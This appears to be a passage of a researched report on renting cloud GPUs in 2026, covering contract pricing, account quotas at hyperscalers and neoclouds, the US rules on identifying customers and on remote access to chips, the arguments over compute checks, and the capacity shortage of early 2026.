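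A customer with steady work can reduce this risk by renting the minimum it needs on several one-year contracts that end at different times. Renting half the machines at $1.70 and half at $2.35 would have cost an average of $2.03. The customer gives up the chance of getting the lowest price for every machine, but never has to replace a whole cluster during a shortage.

The cheap auctions of August 2024 and the shortage of March 2026 were 19 months apart. Long delays in supply make such swings likely, because companies order servers when rents are high and receive them many months later, when demand may have changed. Servers ordered in the autumn of 2026 will arrive around the middle of 2027, and SpaceX's contracts with its large customers let either side leave on 90 days' notice, so a lot of capacity could come onto the market quickly.

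JPMorgan expects AI chip shipments to reach 23.3 million in 2027, 43 per cent more than in 2026. That could produce another glut, so a renter who can wait may get a better price next year. But shipments grew even faster in 2026, and rents still rose.

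## Opening an account: payment, identity and spending limits

Anyone with a valid card can usually open an account at a hyperscaler within minutes, but a new account typically can't run any GPUs. Hyperscalers check payment and contact details at signup, then set a separate quota for how many expensive machines the account may run at once. Some smaller GPU clouds let customers start the same day if they pay in advance. Others, especially those that rent out large clusters, send every new customer to a sales team.

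### Signing up with a hyperscaler

A new AWS customer enters an email address, contact details, a payment method and a billing address, and says whether the account is personal or for a business. AWS then sends a code to the customer's phone. AWS normally activates the account within minutes but can take up to 24 hours, and it sometimes emails to ask for more information. Customers in India may have to complete extra verification. The standard steps do not include a question about what the customer plans to run.

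Google Cloud starts most new customers on a 90-day free trial with $300 of credit. They still have to provide a card or another payment method, which Google Cloud uses to verify their identity and reduce fraud. It places a temporary hold of up to $1 on the card, and in some countries customers may also have to verify a bank account.

Sign-up can fail if the customer's name and address don't match the card issuer's records. Google Cloud may also reject prepaid cards, virtual cards and some business cards. A customer with unpaid bills on another Google account has to settle them first. Google's systems also check the customer's network and browser, so an honest customer's sign-up may fail if they connect through a VPN.

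Trial accounts are no use for renting GPUs. Google Cloud doesn't let them add GPUs or request a higher quota, and Microsoft doesn't raise quotas for free Azure trials either. Switching to a paid account lifts these restrictions but doesn't guarantee access to GPUs. On Azure, upgrading removes the trial's spending limit but doesn't raise the quotas. Akinbade (2025) explained this in *Upgraded my Azure subscription from trial to pay-as-you-go* to a customer who had just upgraded and still couldn't start a machine.

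AWS is also introducing a simpler sign-up, so far for a limited number of customers, who can log in with an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon account. When AWS asks for payment details, it places a $1 hold that lasts three to five days, according to its page *Sign up for Amazon (new)*.

The simpler account lets paying customers set a monthly spend limit, which the standard account doesn't, according to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*. This appeals to anyone worried about leaving a machine on by mistake. But customers with the simpler account can't choose their region, which matters when GPUs are available in only some regions, and they can't buy Capacity Blocks. Someone who mainly wants GPUs is probably better off with the standard account, or can start with the simpler one and activate the missing features later.

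### Signing up with a neocloud or a marketplace

Neoclouds differ in how they open accounts. Lambda rents single machines to customers who register a card, but it must approve cluster rentals. CoreWeave mostly sells large contracts, and in 2025 a new customer had to get an account through its sales team. Approval is part of negotiating the contract, so there is no standard waiting time.

Customers of Runpod, a GPU cloud that also lists machines owned by outside hosts, load money into an account and rent machines until it runs out. In 2025 Runpod capped new accounts at $80 an hour across all their machines, though customers could ask support for a higher limit. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, that cap allows 26 H100s at once, which is plenty for most individuals. A company would need about 17 months to spend a million dollars at that rate.

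Marketplaces such as Vast.ai also sell credit in advance. SF Compute sets a compute limit for each account, and a big order again involves talking to its staff.

These companies often change their limits and sign-up rules. A buyer with a deadline should check the current limit before depositing a large sum, particularly if the company gives refunds only as credit.

### The default GPU quota is usually zero

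AWS measures quotas in vCPUs, or virtual processor cores, even for GPU machines. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European cloud, lists a default quota of zero for the P and G families, which contain its NVIDIA GPU machines, and five vCPUs for ordinary machines. Spot rental has a separate quota, which is also zero for both GPU families, according to AWS's *Spot Instance quotas*. AWS may give new or little-used accounts less than the default.

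AWS's default quotas were once much higher. An undated article by Cloudsoft, a software company, lists the documented defaults as 128 vCPUs for the P family and 1,152 for ordinary machines. That P quota would cover one node of eight A100s, which needs 96 vCPUs, but not a node of eight H100s, which needs 192.

To work out what to ask for, multiply the number of machines by the vCPUs in each. Jamison (2026), in *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, a guide on AWS's site for start-ups, lists 16 vCPUs for a machine with one H100. The 64-H100 training job used as an example earlier would therefore need

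8 nodes × 192 vCPUs = 1,536 vCPUs.

All on-demand machines in the P family share one quota. A customer running two H100 nodes, one H200 node and one A100 node uses 384 + 192 + 96 = 672 vCPUs. Stopped machines don't count toward it, but capacity reservations do, even when empty.

Google counts GPUs instead, which is simpler, but it applies two limits at once. According to Google Cloud, a customer needs a quota for the GPU model in the chosen region and a global quota for GPUs of all types. A customer with a quota for eight H100s in Iowa can't rent any of them if the global quota is zero. Google's documentation confirms that new accounts have a global quota but doesn't give its size. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports quotas of zero both globally and for two cheaper GPU models.

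Google has no standard on-demand quota for the H200 and newer chips, so customers have to rent them another way, such as through spot or a reservation. A project that has never requested a spot quota can run spot machines on its standard quota, but once it requests one, its spot machines can never use the standard quota again.

New Azure Machine Learning customers also start with no GPU cores, though they get 24 to 300 ordinary cores per region, depending on the type of subscription, according to Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning*. The same applies to ordinary Azure virtual machines. When Pranav (2024) tried to start an A100 machine, Azure reported that the machine needed 24 vCPUs and that "0 vCPUs (of 0)" remained. Azure, too, has two limits, one for each machine family and one for all machines in a region, and enforces both.

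### Getting an increase

A customer requests more quota on the provider's website or with a command, giving the machine family, the region and the new limit. Requesting and holding a higher quota is free until the customer starts a machine, so it makes sense to ask well before needing the GPUs, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* recommends.

Most of these quotas apply to a single region, so a customer who has quota in Virginia but finds no free machines there can't move to Oregon unless they also have quota for that region. Someone who may need to search several regions should request quota in all of them at the start. AWS also has separate quotas for on-demand machines, spot machines and Capacity Blocks, so customers should request quota for each type they might use.

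AWS usually approves small quota increases automatically and passes larger ones to its support staff, who can grant all, part or none of the request. Paying for faster technical support doesn't speed this up, because quota requests get no priority, according to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*. Jamison puts the typical wait at 15 minutes to 48 hours. Activating the account can take up to 24 hours more, so a new AWS customer might have permission to run GPUs within an hour or might wait three days, or longer if AWS refuses the first request.

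Jamison attributes refusals to too little usage history or too large an increase. New GPU customers may have opened the account only to rent GPUs, and they can't build up a history of using them until AWS lets them start. Jamison suggests asking for a smaller increase first or sending AWS Support a business case. For the 64-GPU job, one node would be a more realistic first request than eight, but a team that needs all eight at once can't do much with one.

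Google decides most requests automatically, based on whether the machines are available, how long the customer has used Google Cloud and other factors that it keeps secret, partly to stop people gaming the process. Human reviewers handle some requests and can take a customer's circumstances into account. Google may also ask for an advance payment, which it credits against future bills.

Because of this secrecy, a customer who is refused can't tell whether to wait, pay in advance or try another region. *Unable to increase GPU quota* describes an attempt to get one small GPU to fine-tune a Korean speech model, at an expected cost of $35 to $140 a month. Google's form would only accept "a new quota value between 0 and 0".

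Other customers have remained stuck despite proving their identity or having paid Google before. *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey* describes a student who completed a full identity check and waited nearly 72 hours for an answer, after which Google's billing support suggested contacting Sales. Sales may not help either. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, miend describes automatic refusals despite a long billing history. Google's sales team then declined to help because the project was personal and did not belong to an organisation.

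These cases show that a working card, a verified identity and a record of paying bills are sometimes not enough to get even one cheap GPU from Google. They can't be used to estimate how often Google refuses, because people rarely write forum posts about requests that went smoothly.

The table compares what a new account can run on its first day with what it can run later. Any rental still depends on finding a free machine.

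| Provider | First day | After approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS, on-demand or spot | No GPUs by default | One H100 per 16 vCPUs of quota, or a node of eight for 192 |
| Google Cloud, free trial | No GPUs | No increases; the customer has to switch to a paid account |
| Google Cloud, paid account | No GPUs in the case reported above; Google gives no standard figure | GPUs within both the global and the regional quota; no standard on-demand quota for H200s or newer chips |
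| Azure | No GPUs by default | GPU machines within both the regional and the family quota |
| Lambda, single machines | Machines that are free, within any limit on the account | More machines if Lambda raises the limit |
| Lambda, clusters | None | 16 GPUs or more, once the customer has paid the invoice |
| CoreWeave | None without an agreement with its sales team | Whatever the contract covers |
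| Runpod | About 26 H100s at $3 each, under the 2025 cap of $80 an hour | More if support raises the cap |
| SF Compute | GPU time within the account's compute limit | Larger deals through its staff |

For a first purchase of one to eight GPUs, a small prepaid provider is therefore likely to be faster than a hyperscaler. The advantage mostly disappears for customers who already have a suitable quota.

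### Why providers limit new accounts

Cloud companies often supply machines first and charge for them later, so every new account is in effect a small loan. The most a provider can lose is roughly

GPUs allowed × price per GPU-hour × hours until someone notices.

Suppose a new account could run 64 H100s at $6.90 per GPU-hour, the rate AWS introduced in June 2025. If the card were stolen and nobody noticed, the unpaid bill would be about $26,500 after a 60-hour weekend and $318,000 after 30 days. A quota of eight GPUs would reduce both figures by seven-eighths, and a quota of zero would remove the risk until AWS had reviewed a request to raise it. AWS says in *How do I increase my service quotas* that one purpose of its limits is to reduce "billing risks for new customers."

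Cryptocurrency mining makes the fraud worse, because a thief can use it to turn GPU time into money without finding customers. If mining earned 10 cents an hour on a GPU that rents for $3 an hour, an honest renter would lose $2.90 an hour, so almost no honest renter would mine. A thief using someone else's card would keep the 10 cents. With 1,000 GPUs, the thief would make $2,400 a day and leave somebody else with a $72,000 bill.

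The victim may also be an existing customer whose account a thief has taken over. Cloudsoft recommends low limits because an intruder who wants to mine cryptocurrency can run only as many machines as the quota allows. A company that raises its quota for one large job and never lowers it risks a much larger bill.

Prepayment protects a provider from customers who don't pay, but not completely from stolen cards. The card's owner can dispute the charge weeks later and get the money back from the provider, which can't recover the GPU-hours the thief has already used. That would explain why a prepaid service such as Runpod still caps hourly spending.

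Quotas also ration scarce machines. AWS and Google Cloud both use them to stop a sudden surge in one customer's use from leaving others without capacity, and Google Cloud considers availability when it decides on a quota request. A refusal may therefore be due to a shortage rather than anything about the customer, and the same request could succeed a few months later. Approval doesn't reserve machines, and Google Cloud warns that a customer with unused quota may still find none available.

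Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, though. AWS's zero default covers its cheaper GPU machines as well as those with H100s, and it also covers several families without GPUs, including machines with very large memories. Most of these machines can run up a large bill quickly, so fear of unpaid bills explains the default better than a shortage of AI chips does.

### A credit limit is not a check on purpose

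A provider learns little from any of this about what a customer intends to do with the GPUs. A credit limit restricts how much the customer could leave unpaid. To check purpose, the provider would look at the job itself, for example whether someone planned to train a model for writing malicious software, and might turn away a customer with excellent credit.

AWS's quota process does cover the customer's purpose. Jamison advises customers to prepare a justification with the use case, the expected size of the job and how long they will need the machines. But one suggested description, "Large-scale AI model training", would fit almost any large training run. The refusals that Jamison lists depend on the account's history and the size of the increase requested. The description probably serves mainly to show that the customer has a real need and is likely to pay.

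After AWS grants a P-family quota, the customer can use it for any job that the terms of service allow, without a new request for each one. Google bans mining during its free trial to protect the free credit, but trial accounts can't run GPUs anyway.

Credit checks and checks for dangerous uses can also give opposite results. A credit check rates a student with a harmless project and a new account as risky, and an established company with years of paid invoices as safe, whatever the company plans to train. Credit limits therefore fall hardest on small, new customers and loosen as a customer spends more. A check for dangerous uses would need to look most closely at the largest jobs, which is closer to what some governments have proposed.

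Sales teams learn more about customers than automated forms do. Someone negotiating a several-month cluster rental will normally have to name the company, describe the work and show that the company can pay. The provider then has a chance to ask about purpose, but the salesperson also has a reason to close the deal.

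## Customer checks that governments require

As of December 2026, no general US law requires cloud companies to verify the identity of everyone who rents their GPUs. The government proposed such a requirement in January 2024 but appears never to have finalised it. Under a narrower rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, overseas data centres need a licence to supply more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other places, so the data centres now have to find out who owns their customers.

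Sanctions law forbids US companies to do business with people and organisations on the government's blocked lists, and the Treasury can fine a provider that serves one of them by mistake. Providers therefore have a strong reason to compare customers' names with the lists, but the law doesn't require a particular identity check.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required US companies to have a written programme for identifying foreign customers if they rented out computers on which customers could run their own software. That description covers almost any GPU rental, including a free trial.

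Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, contact details and source of payment, and the places from which the customer would use the service. A company would also have had to name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controlled it or owned at least 25 per cent. The provider could check these details against documents, by other methods or both. It would also have had to log the internet address and time of each visit to the account, and keep its records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

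The proposal exempted US customers, but they would still have faced some questions because providers first had to establish that these customers and their owners were American. Providers could offer restricted accounts during the checks, so the proposal would not necessarily have delayed every first rental.

A provider could have avoided the identity checks if the government approved its programme for detecting signs of abuse, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. It would still have had to comply with the second part of the proposal, which concerned large training runs.

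A provider would have had 15 days to report any deal that it knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would have included:

- the customer's identity and means of payment
- the estimated number of operations and the type of chip
- the expected start and end dates
- the measures protecting the finished model from theft.

The duty also applied if a provider agreed to train a harmless model and later had reason to think it would become dangerous, in which case the 15 days would start then. The civil penalty for breaking the rules could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

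The proposal left the size of a reportable model to later rules. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per H100-hour, reaching that threshold takes about 71 million GPU-hours, which would cost $196 million at the October rent of $2.74 per hour. The reports would have covered only a handful of very large customers, while the identity checks would have applied even to a foreigner renting one GPU for an hour.

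Commerce took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which called for the training reports. The identity checks are based on a different order, Executive Order 13984, and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice from March, extends the emergency behind that order for another year. Commerce could therefore still try to finalise the identity checks.

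### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November, US export controls restricted where advanced chips could go, but generally not who could use them over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

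This left buying chips much more tightly restricted than renting them. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes guidance from June on chip sales to companies headquartered in China and the other listed places. Sellers needed a licence wherever the customer operated. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy 1,000 H100s without a licence, but it could rent them from a nearby data centre.

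The new rule aims to close that gap. BIS says in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies should not be able to get around restrictions on chips by using data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates remote access by controlling the supply of chips. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to restricted customers. A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo,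 including China (here including Hong Kong), Russia and Iran.

BIS decides on each licence application individually. The exporter or data centre has to apply, so a renter can't solve the problem alone.

#### How many chips reach the threshold

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), another law firm's summary. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives

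1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

A data centre would therefore cross the threshold with 758 H100s, or about 95 eight-GPU nodes. It would take only 334 of the faster B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

Renting 758 H100s at $2.74 per GPU-hour costs about $1.5 million a month and provides 7.7 × 10²³ operations in that month. At that rate, reaching the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order would take almost 11 years. So the new threshold is far below the largest training runs, but far above what most renters use.

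TPP measures how fast chips can compute, not how long a customer uses them. On its face, the rule lets a Chinese company use 757 H100s for a year without a licence, but requires one to use 1,000 H100s for a day.

The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading machines over several buildings. Data centres are linked if their network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is allowed on its own. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest.

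It is unclear whether operators must add up the computing power they supply to different customers. Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for computing power supplied to restricted "companies", while the Wiley alert refers to computing power supplied to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, the total is over the threshold, but each customer is far below it. A cautious operator would probably count them together until BIS clarifies the rule.

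#### What a provider may ask a renter

The rule requires data centres to check their customers carefully, including whether people in the restricted places own or control them, directly or indirectly. A provider can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts.

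Ownership and headquarters are separate questions. Suppose a Singaporean company owns 70 per cent of a start-up and a Chinese fund owns the other 30 per cent. The data centre has to look into the Chinese stake, but the start-up's ultimate parent may still be in Singapore. If so, the licence requirement wouldn't apply to the start-up's rentals. The requirement would apply if a Chinese company controlled the Singaporean parent.

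Renters far below the threshold may get these questions too, because a data centre that counts all its restricted customers together has to identify each one. A company renting GPUs overseas can save time by preparing a chart that shows its owners, up to the ultimate parent, and the country where each is headquartered.

The rule also gives providers a reason to ask what customers will use the GPUs for. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products to show shoppers or posts to show social media users. A Chinese online retailer could rent 2,000 H100s abroad to run its recommendations, but its provider would need a licence if the retailer used them to train a chatbot. The same machines can do both jobs, so the provider has to take the customer's word or find a way to monitor how the customer uses them.

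The rule doesn't seem to cover rentals inside the US. BIS describes the rule's target as foreign data centres, and installing a chip in Virginia is not an export. The rule may therefore not require a licence when a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s there, although sanctions and other restrictions could still apply. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer.

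#### The 90-day deadline

If a data centre was already supplying more than the threshold to restricted customers when BIS published the rule, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Data centres that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which could prevent them from buying more US chips.

The data centre has to have the licence by then, and a pending application is not enough. A Chinese-headquartered customer with a large overseas rental should therefore ask now whether its provider has applied, and what happens to any advance payment if BIS refuses.

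A data centre that crosses the threshold later needs a licence for the change. For example, it might buy 1,000 H100s for a Brazilian bank and, when the bank leaves, want to rent them to a Chinese developer. The new use requires a licence even if the original purchase was legal and the current operator had no part in the original export.

The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or the method for adding up linked sites. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable".

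Another part of the rule may affect renters with no link to China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with US headquarters or a US parent and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Local neoclouds in these countries may therefore find it harder to add machines than US hyperscalers with data centres there.

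### Congress and other countries

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the main US export-control law to explicitly cover remote access. BIS would rely less on its own interpretation of what counts as an export. The House vote alone doesn't change what providers have to do.

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates companies that develop, sell or use AI systems, and it doesn't require GPU providers to identify renters. Developers must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. That is about 7.1 million H100-hours, or about $20 million at $2.74 per H100-hour. The UK does not appear to have a law requiring identity checks on people who rent computing power.

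China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities for services such as internet access, domain names and messaging. Chinese cloud companies generally require real-name registration to rent machines in mainland China. Registration identifies the renter but doesn't check what the renter plans to train.

### The case for checks on large rentals

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) made an early, detailed case for compulsory checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that governments adapt the rules that require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Providers would identify customers whose use of computing power exceeded a threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases.

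Egan and Heim argue that the most capable models need so much computing power that few customers can afford it and few providers can supply it. A government could therefore learn about the most important training runs without involving most renters, and could get early warning of a sudden advance. They want the threshold to change over time, because better methods let developers get the same capability from fewer operations.

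They also argue that renting gives governments finer control than selling chips does. Once a company has received 1,000 H100s, a government can't easily get them back. With a rental, the provider can reduce the number of machines or switch them all off. A government could therefore let ordinary foreign customers rent and still intervene if one turned out to be dangerous. It has to decide on a sales ban in advance, with less information.

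This advantage lasts only until the job finishes. Ending a rental doesn't recover a model the customer has already downloaded, and the download may take only minutes.

The 2024 proposal might have been too slow for some runs. At the assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in three days. Unless the customer had signed well before starting, a provider that reported the deal on the fifteenth day could do so long after the model was finished. For the largest clusters, a check would therefore have to come before the machines start. With 758 H100s, the same run would take 39 days, leaving time to stop it.

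### Objections and replies

#### Cost and privacy

Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS* that the 2024 proposal would impose potentially burdensome checks like those in banking. They also noted its "expansive" definition of cloud services, which covered businesses such as content delivery networks, companies that store copies of websites close to their visitors.

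The burden would probably be heaviest for small providers, which have fewer customers to spread the cost of compliance staff and software across. i2Coalition, a trade body whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, represented many of them in the debate (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024).

Much of this objection goes away if checks are required only above a threshold. If one identity check costs $20, it makes a $3 rental more than seven times as expensive, but adds almost nothing to a $1.5 million monthly bill. Large customers also tend to negotiate with a sales team, which already learns a good deal about them.

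The privacy objection is that, under the 2024 proposal, even small providers would have had to store foreign customers' payment details and records of when and from where they logged in. Thieves could steal those records, and a government could use them to track a journalist or a dissident. The proposal required safeguards such as encryption and limits on sharing, but not collecting the data would be safer. A high threshold also helps here, because it exempts almost all individuals.

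Both objections are therefore strong against identifying every renter but much weaker against checking a few hundred very large ones. Even with a threshold, as the November rule shows, a provider may still need to ask smaller customers about their owners to work out whether it has reached the limit.

#### Stolen accounts and front companies

The think tank ITIF doubts that identity checks would stop skilled attackers. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) cites Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. ITIF also warns that the paperwork could divert money and staff from detecting attacks.

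This is a good argument against relying on identity checks to prevent hacking, which may need only a few ordinary machines. It is weaker for large training runs. Someone who took over an honest customer's account and rented 758 H100s would add about $50,000 a day to the bill, and the customer would probably notice before the training was finished.

A front company is a more serious problem for checks on large rentals. It can have real documents, pay its bills and name a local director as its owner. A provider can search company registers, but many countries' registers don't show who ultimately controls a business. Government agencies may know more about such companies than providers do, which is an argument for letting providers consult those agencies.

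#### Orders divided among providers

A customer can also stay under a threshold by using several sellers. A Chinese company that wanted 3,000 H100s could rent 750 from each of four unconnected data centre operators. Each operator would supply 11.9 million TPP, just under the limit, and might not know about the other three.

The usual reply is that dividing a training run makes it much slower, because ordinary connections between data centres can't match the network inside a cluster. For conventional training of a large model, the slowdown is a strong deterrent.

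A threshold for each data centre is weak for work that needs little communication between machines. Customers can run copies of a finished model in as many places as they like, and RLBoost showed that scattered machines can also do much of the work in reinforcement learning. As developers use more of their computing power for such work, the threshold will miss more of that computing.

If providers reported their customers to a shared register, a government could detect orders split between sellers by adding up the GPUs rented by one company, or by several companies with the same owner. But the register would make the privacy problem worse, because it would reveal customers' business plans and be a valuable target for hackers.

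#### Sellers in other countries

If only US providers have to check their customers, a customer who wants to avoid the checks can rent from a foreign provider. The 2024 proposal covered US companies and the foreign firms that resell their services. It would not have applied to a foreign provider renting out its own H100s, so US companies could have lost customers without the government learning anything about them.

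The November rule deals with this better because it applies to covered US chips anywhere in the world, even inside a foreign-made server, so a Malaysian data centre can't escape it by having no US owner. BIS has less power to inspect a data centre in Malaysia than one in Virginia, but it can threaten to cut off future chips. It also says it may impose import restrictions or tighter export controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

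That threat works best on data centres that plan to keep buying US chips. A company that already has all the machines it wants, or is willing to buy more from smugglers, has less to lose. Egan and Heim therefore recommend that the US persuade other countries to adopt similar checks, which would give local authorities the power to inspect records and punish false declarations.

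## Finding machines that are free

Providers post prices for GPUs even when none are available, so a customer with a working payment card and enough quota can still be unable to rent one.

### What happens when nothing is free

When no machine is free, a request usually fails quickly. On AWS, the launch stops within seconds with the error "InsufficientInstanceCapacity". Google Cloud reports that the zone (a group of data centres within a region) has run out of resources, and Azure reports that allocation failed. The customer pays nothing for a failed on-demand request, but the request doesn't join a queue, so many renters write a short script that tries several zones every few minutes.

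A request that exceeds the customer's quota also fails at once, but AWS gives a different error, "VcpuLimitExceeded". Customers can use the error to tell whether they need a higher quota or should try again when machines are free. A machine that a customer has stopped to save money may also fail to restart, because AWS can give its GPUs to someone else in the meantime.

Machines can run out long before average use reaches 100 per cent. Suppose a provider has N nodes, customers arrive at random to rent one node each, and those who find none free go elsewhere. If customers would occupy A nodes on average when nobody was refused, then

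share refused = (A^N ÷ N!) ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^N/N!).

The Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out this formula for telephone lines. The table below shows its results for a provider with 100 nodes. The last column is for an occasional customer who needs eight nodes at once.

| Nodes customers want, on average | Nodes in use, on average | One-node requests that fail | Eight-node requests that fail |
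| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84 | 83 | 1% | 14% |
| 95 | 90 | 5% | 44% |
| 104 | 94 | 10% | 66% |

The provider might charge the same price in all three cases. A customer who wants one node would hardly notice the difference, but one who wants 64 GPUs would go from usually succeeding to usually failing.

### How often renters found machines

From 13 to 18 March 2026, Jeong and colleagues checked every hour which GPU machines they could get as spot rentals in AWS's Oregon region. H100s adequate for running Llama 3 405B, a very large open-weight model from Meta, were available 28.64 per cent of the time. They could never get a B200. Machines with smaller GPUs, such as the L4, A10G and L40S, were often available when the H100s and B200s were not.

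If each attempt had an independent 28.64 per cent chance of success, a customer would need 3.5 attempts on average, and the first ten would all fail about 3 per cent of the time. In practice, a region with no machines at noon probably has none at one o'clock either, so ten attempts in a row would all fail much more often than that.

These figures cover one region for less than a week during a shortage. They also measure only spot capacity, which is what AWS has left after serving other customers, so on-demand H100s may have been easier to get.

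In *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked A100s on the Vast.ai marketplace before the shortage. Every 30 minutes for ten days, they recorded how many were free, how many were rented, and the prices of both. Each day, more GPUs were free in the daytime than at night. Few of the GPUs in any one region were suitable for fine-tuning a language model, so a large total for the whole marketplace could be misleading.

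The median A100 price was about 60 per cent of the 90th-percentile price, which only a tenth of prices exceeded. A customer who could choose when to rent might therefore save a lot, though some of the expensive machines may have been better. A standard statistical forecast closely matched the changes in price and availability, but the test lasted only ten days, and Kong and colleagues warn that forecasts may work less well for other chips and regions.

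### The shortage of early 2026

According to SemiAnalysis, customers took most of the remaining spare GPUs in January and February. By March, on-demand machines of every type were sold out, and H100s, H200s and B200s were becoming almost impossible to rent for any length of time. Most providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none available and none coming off contract. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single nodes, which shut out small customers.

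Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to come online before August or September. High prices didn't guarantee that a machine was available. Customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for spot B200s at AWS during the period when Jeong and colleagues couldn't get one in Oregon.

SemiAnalysis arranges rentals, so it sees the market closely, but it also has a reason to describe GPUs as hard to find without help. Customers who had found machines easily would also have had less reason to contact it. The AWS measurements, by researchers with no stake in GPU rentals, support its account at least for the newest chips.

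Even Anthropic, which had plenty of money, ran short of computing power. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how its subscribers began using up their allowance faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when demand was highest. This encouraged them to move some of their work to quieter hours, but that could only partly relieve the shortage while demand was growing quickly.

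In a shortage, it can make sense for a customer to keep renting an idle machine. Leaving an eight-H100 node on for 14 hours overnight at $3.53 per GPU-hour costs $395. If having no node the next day would cost the customer $4,000 in delays, keeping it is worthwhile when the chance of failing to get another is above about 10 per cent.

### Why so few GPUs are available for short rentals

A provider takes a risk by keeping machines for on-demand customers. Suppose it can rent out an H100 for a year at $2.35 an hour, the contract price in March, or on-demand at $2.74, the average for completed neocloud rentals in October. Before sales costs, the on-demand machine has to be rented 86 per cent of the time to earn as much. Erlang's formula implies that a provider with 100 nodes can keep them that busy while refusing only 2 per cent of one-node requests, but a provider with ten nodes would have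 to refuse about a third.

Long contracts also make it easier for a provider to borrow, and they let it sign a few large deals instead of finding dozens of small customers. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers often sign these contracts and pass the capacity on to an AI lab. The neocloud can then borrow more cheaply because its customer has excellent credit, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the income.

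CoreWeave earned 96 per cent of its 2024 revenue from contracts that committed customers to pay whether or not they used the machines, according to its March 2025 prospectus. The contracts averaged about four years. Its other customers together brought in less than $80 million in 2024, before the 2026 shortage.

The same pattern then spread through much of the market. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 6 December, reports SemiAnalysis's view that rentals for less than three years were almost at a standstill for most of 2026. Large AI labs and hyperscalers could raise money more easily than other customers, and they took nearly all the new capacity on five-year contracts.

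#### Subletting

Some customers with contracts divided up their clusters and sublet the parts. This could be very profitable. A company that had rented 64 H100s for a year at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 might have sublet them at $2.35 from March. Over the remaining seven months it would have made

$0.65 × 64 × 730 × 7 ≈ $213,000,

before the cost of finding and supporting tenants.

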